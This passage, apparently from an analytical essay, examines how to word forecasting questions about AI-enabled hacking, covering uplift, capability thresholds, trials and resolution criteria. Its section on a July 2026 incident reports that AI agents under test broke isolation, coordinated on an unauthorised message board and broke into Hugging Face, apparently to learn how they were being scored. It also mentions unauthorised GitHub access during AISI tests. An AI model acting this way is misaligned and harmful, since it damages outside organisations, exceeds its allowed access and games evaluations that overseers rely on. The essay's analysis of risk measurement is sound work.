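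Anthropic's best definition of uplift is in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards). Anthropic scores a jailbreak partly on "capability gain (also known as uplift)", which is how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The score falls if an attacker needs expertise to pick out the useful answers. One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would score highly. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw. The model's answer is the same in both cases, but attackers' other tools have improved. Ratings on this scale are still assessors' judgements rather than measurements of attackers.

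### Thresholds that labs cross as a precaution

A developer may act as if a model has reached a threshold before knowing whether it has. OpenAI did this in December 2025, when it began planning as though every new model could reach the High threshold. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) links the change to OpenAI's models' scores on a set of capture-the-flag challenges, which had risen from 27% to 76% in three months.

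OpenAI's wording was ambiguous again with Astra, this time about the next threshold up, Critical. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments, the company "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said Astra "may" meet the threshold. If a forecasting question had asked whether OpenAI would declare a model Critical by the end of August, both sides could have claimed to be right.

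Labs are sensible to take precautions early when acting too late could be disastrous, but this makes their announcements a poor measure of whether a model has reached a threshold. Suppose a lab announces precautions whenever it sees at least a 10% chance that a model has reached the threshold, and the chance averages 30% among the models it flags. If its estimates are accurate, about seven in ten announcements will concern models that haven't reached it, though the lab may still be right to make them all.

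The threshold can also change before the deadline. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its framework, so a question about "Critical" should specify version 2 and become void if OpenAI stops using it. A careful version would ask whether OpenAI will state that a model *meets* the threshold, with "may meet" and "cannot rule out" counting as No. Such a question is useful for predicting what OpenAI will do, but neither answer would show how many more break-ins a beginner, a gang or a state could manage with the model's help.

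### A break-in with no attacker

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the agents ran on an unreleased model, which OpenAI says was not Astra. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scoring them.

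No person was trying to break into Hugging Face, so nobody could compare an attacker's chances with and without AI. The incident was still serious. After it and the first results from Astra, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold.

Something similar may have happened at AISI. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute disclosed unauthorised access to GitHub during its tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

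The question "Will AI carry out a cyberattack on a major technology company?" would have resolved Yes in July, and a reader might have taken that as news about criminals. The replacement question about use avoids this by requiring that a person directed the work. Anyone worried about agents that act on their own needs a separate question, such as whether an AI system will break into an outside organisation's computers without being told to.

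### Testing the questions on 2026

One way to test a question is to apply it to past events. The table does this for the five replacements, with the deadlines moved to 5 December 2026. "Open" means the event doesn't settle the question.

| Event | Capability | Access | Uplift | Use | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project Glasswing | Yes | Open: selected organisations only | Open: no comparison | Open: defenders | Open |
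| wp2shell | Yes | Yes | Open: one expert | Open: a defender | Open |
| RAND's trial | Open: practice systems | Open: practice systems | Open: too few novices | Open: volunteers | Open |
| RAND's retest with an agent | Open: practice systems | Open: practice systems | Open: no novices | Open: researchers | Open |
| Google's criminal case, May | Open: exploit only skips a login check | Open: same reason | Open: no comparison | Yes | Open |
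| PHP2Shell | Open: experts' share unclear | Open: some access restricted | Open: no comparison | Open: flaws already public | Open: no loss figure |
| Hugging Face break-in | Open: may not have needed a new flaw | Open: unreleased model | Open: nobody to help | Open: no human attacker | Open: no loss figure |

Only four of the 35 cells contain a Yes, and none of those is about uplift or harm. Much of what made AI hacking famous in 2026 therefore did not help answer the question about low-skilled attackers.

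Several answers each depend on one clause in the question. If the capability question had banned all human help after the first prompt, wp2shell wouldn't have counted, because the researcher tested the first find and asked the model to go further. The Yes answer on access assumes that the researcher's $200 account had no special permissions. If the question about use had required a victim, Google's case would have left it unresolved, since Google may have stopped the criminals before they attacked anyone.

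RAND's trial comes closest to settling the uplift question, but it had too few novices to meet the question's minimum sample size. Without that minimum, the answer would have been No, because the novices' gain was just under 20 points and wasn't statistically significant. That answer would have applied to the chatbots of 2025, and RAND published its retest with an agent only four weeks later.

Every entry in the harm column is open because no single event can resolve a question about a yearly total. PHP2Shell's 25 compromised servers would raise the FBI's figure only if the victims reported their losses.

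### What strict wording costs

Trials are slow, so a forecasting question that depends on one will nearly always be resolved with results from last year's AI. RAND's trial used models from around August 2025, and its results came out on 28 May 2026. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports an AISI estimate that the length of hacking tasks leading models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert, doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, new models could handle tasks about four times as long by the time the trial's results came out.

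Attribution is slow too, and often partial. Dream, the firm that investigated the PHP2Shell attack, only "suspects" that the attacker has links to China. A question about state attackers needs to specify whether a suspicion is enough to count as attribution. It also needs a later deadline for the report than for the attack, because investigators may take months to publish.

Causal clauses are worse, because allowing more time doesn't make them easier to resolve. Public reporting has come close to "would not have been possible without AI" in two cases. Google called APT45's arsenal impractical to manage without AI, and Wiz placed the original PHP2Shell exploit at the edge of human ability. Since "impractical" is weaker than "impossible", referees might disagree about whether such statements satisfy the clause.

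Forecasters respond by predicting how the referee will rule. Suppose a forecaster is 60% sure that AI will make some otherwise impossible attack possible, but sees only a 10% chance that anyone could then prove it to the referee's satisfaction. The correct forecast is 6%. A minister who reads "6%" will probably think the danger is small, although the forecaster thinks AI will more likely than not make such an attack possible.

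Dropping the causal clause also has a drawback, because the replacement question about use can resolve Yes on an exploit that the gang could easily have written by hand. The question measures how AI is spreading among criminals, so someone still has to estimate how much the AI helped.

### Making the questions resolve

Whoever needs an answer about uplift can pay for a trial, as AISI did when it commissioned RAND's. A government that wants a forecast for 2027 could announce the trial's design now and let forecasters predict the result. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that researchers standardise their measures of uplift, and that regulators require AI developers to report the uplift their models may provide. They also want a shared database linking AI misuse to malicious activity. That would be a better resolution source for questions about use than scattered company reports.

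*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* gives an example of a clean resolution. In this trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together model a way of making viruses, some with AI and some with only the internet. The preregistered main measure was whether people completed the whole workflow. With AI, 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% without it, or roughly four people against five. A question about a gain of 10 percentage points would have resolved No with some confidence, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +6 points. A question about a gain of 5 points would have remained uncertain. The people with AI probably got further through the intermediate steps, so a vaguer question about whether AI "helped" would have led to disagreement over how to resolve it.

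The tasks should stay the same from year to year. A retest like RAND's is cheap enough to repeat with every new public model, but testing an agent alone addresses only the question about access. To measure uplift, the organisers have to recruit new novices each time and test them with and without the current agent. They also need tasks hard enough to remain difficult as models improve, and should keep the solutions secret so that future models can't learn them in training.

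**Conditional pairs.** Forecasters can say how much one event would change their minds about another if they answer two linked questions:

1. If the uplift trial finds a gain of at least 20 points, will VulnCheck count more than 300 vulnerabilities exploited within a month of publication in the first half of 2028?
2. If the trial finds a smaller gain, will VulnCheck count more than 300?

The count for the first half of 2026 was roughly 200. Only one of the two questions will resolve, and the other will be void. If forecasters answer 50% and 20%, they think the trial is closely related to what happens outside the laboratory. If they answer 32% and 30%, they expect its result to be of little use for predicting real attacks, and the money might be better spent on something else.

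The gap between the two answers doesn't measure how many attacks the uplift would cause, because rapid AI progress would raise both the novices' scores and the number of exploits professionals write. Forecasters could therefore expect scores and exploits to rise together even if no novice ever attacked anyone.

**Separate questions for beginners and states.** A question about "attackers" that resolves Yes because of a spy agency tells the reader nothing about beginners. But researchers can't recruit a spy agency for a trial, so they need stand-ins, such as teams of professional penetration testers. Professionals may succeed nearly every time without AI, which leaves little room for a higher success rate, so the question should be about time:

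> By 31 December 2027, will a randomised trial find that access to AI at least halves the median time professional teams take to reach a named goal in a defended practice network?

The rest of the wording can follow the question about novices, with failed attempts counted as taking the full time allowed so that the comparison includes the teams that found the task hardest. The AI's safeguards should be off, since a state may be able to get around them. The result would still be an imperfect guide, because the testers lack a state's stock of exploits and its patience.

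The NCSC's assessments are an alternative source for questions about states. Forecasters could be asked whether the agency will rate the help AI gives highly capable states in writing exploits as at least "uplift". Such a question would measure the opinion of well-informed analysts, some of whose evidence is secret. It might never resolve, since the agency left its table of ratings out of the 2025 edition.

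### What a "no" would mean

Whoever writes a question should publish, along with it, what a No would show. For the question about use, a No might mean that criminals had no AI-assisted zero-days, or that nobody had caught them. Suppose that ten gangs have one and that each has a 10% chance of appearing in a public report before the cut-off. The chance that no report appears is

> (1 − 0.1)^10 ≈ 35%

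If a forecaster thought ten such gangs and none were equally likely, a No resolution would lower the probability of ten gangs from 50% to about 26%. That is a substantial change, but it doesn't come close to showing that there were none.

The uplift question is void if nobody runs a qualifying trial, because resolving it No would look like evidence that AI doesn't help. But forecasters get no credit for a voided question, so they may not bother with it. It helps to ask separately whether a qualifying trial will appear.

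### When capability can serve as an early warning

Questions about capability resolve quickly, are cheap to test, and can be answered months before attackers get the same tools. Mythos Preview could write remote exploits in April 2026, months before attackers could download GLM-5.3. Someone who tracked only harm to victims would have missed that warning.

But an early indicator needs evidence that it predicts something. For hacking, that means a record of several tasks, with dates for when each capability reached the public, when novices could use it, and when it turned up in attacks, if it ever did. Only a few such dates exist, and they don't all fall in the expected order. Google reported the criminals' AI-assisted zero-day in May, two months before wp2shell showed that a public model could find and exploit a flaw in WordPress. The criminals had an easier task, since they needed only a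 way past a second login check. A capability question about running code on a stranger's machine, resolved by wp2shell, would have given no advance warning of their zero-day because it covered a harder task.

The biology trial suggests that access to a capable model may not produce uplift. Language models already did well on written biology tests, but novices who used them completed the laboratory work no more often than those who didn't. The gap between capability and uplift may be smaller for hacking agents, which do more of the work themselves. A capability question that resolves No doesn't rule out uplift either, since AI can help a person with parts of a task that it can't yet complete alone.

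A capability question also stops being useful once everybody knows the answer. Suppose a forecaster thinks novices have a 40% chance of substantial uplift if AI can do a certain task and a 5% chance if it can't. If the forecaster is already 98% sure that AI can do it, a Yes moves the estimate for novices from 39.3% to 40%. The replacement capability question has been in that position since April 2026. A harder task, such as breaking into a network while its defenders fight back, would be more useful if its outcome is still in doubt. If the forecaster gave AI a 50% chance of doing that task and the other figures stayed the same, the estimate would start at 22.5% and rise to 40% on a Yes or fall to 5% on a No.
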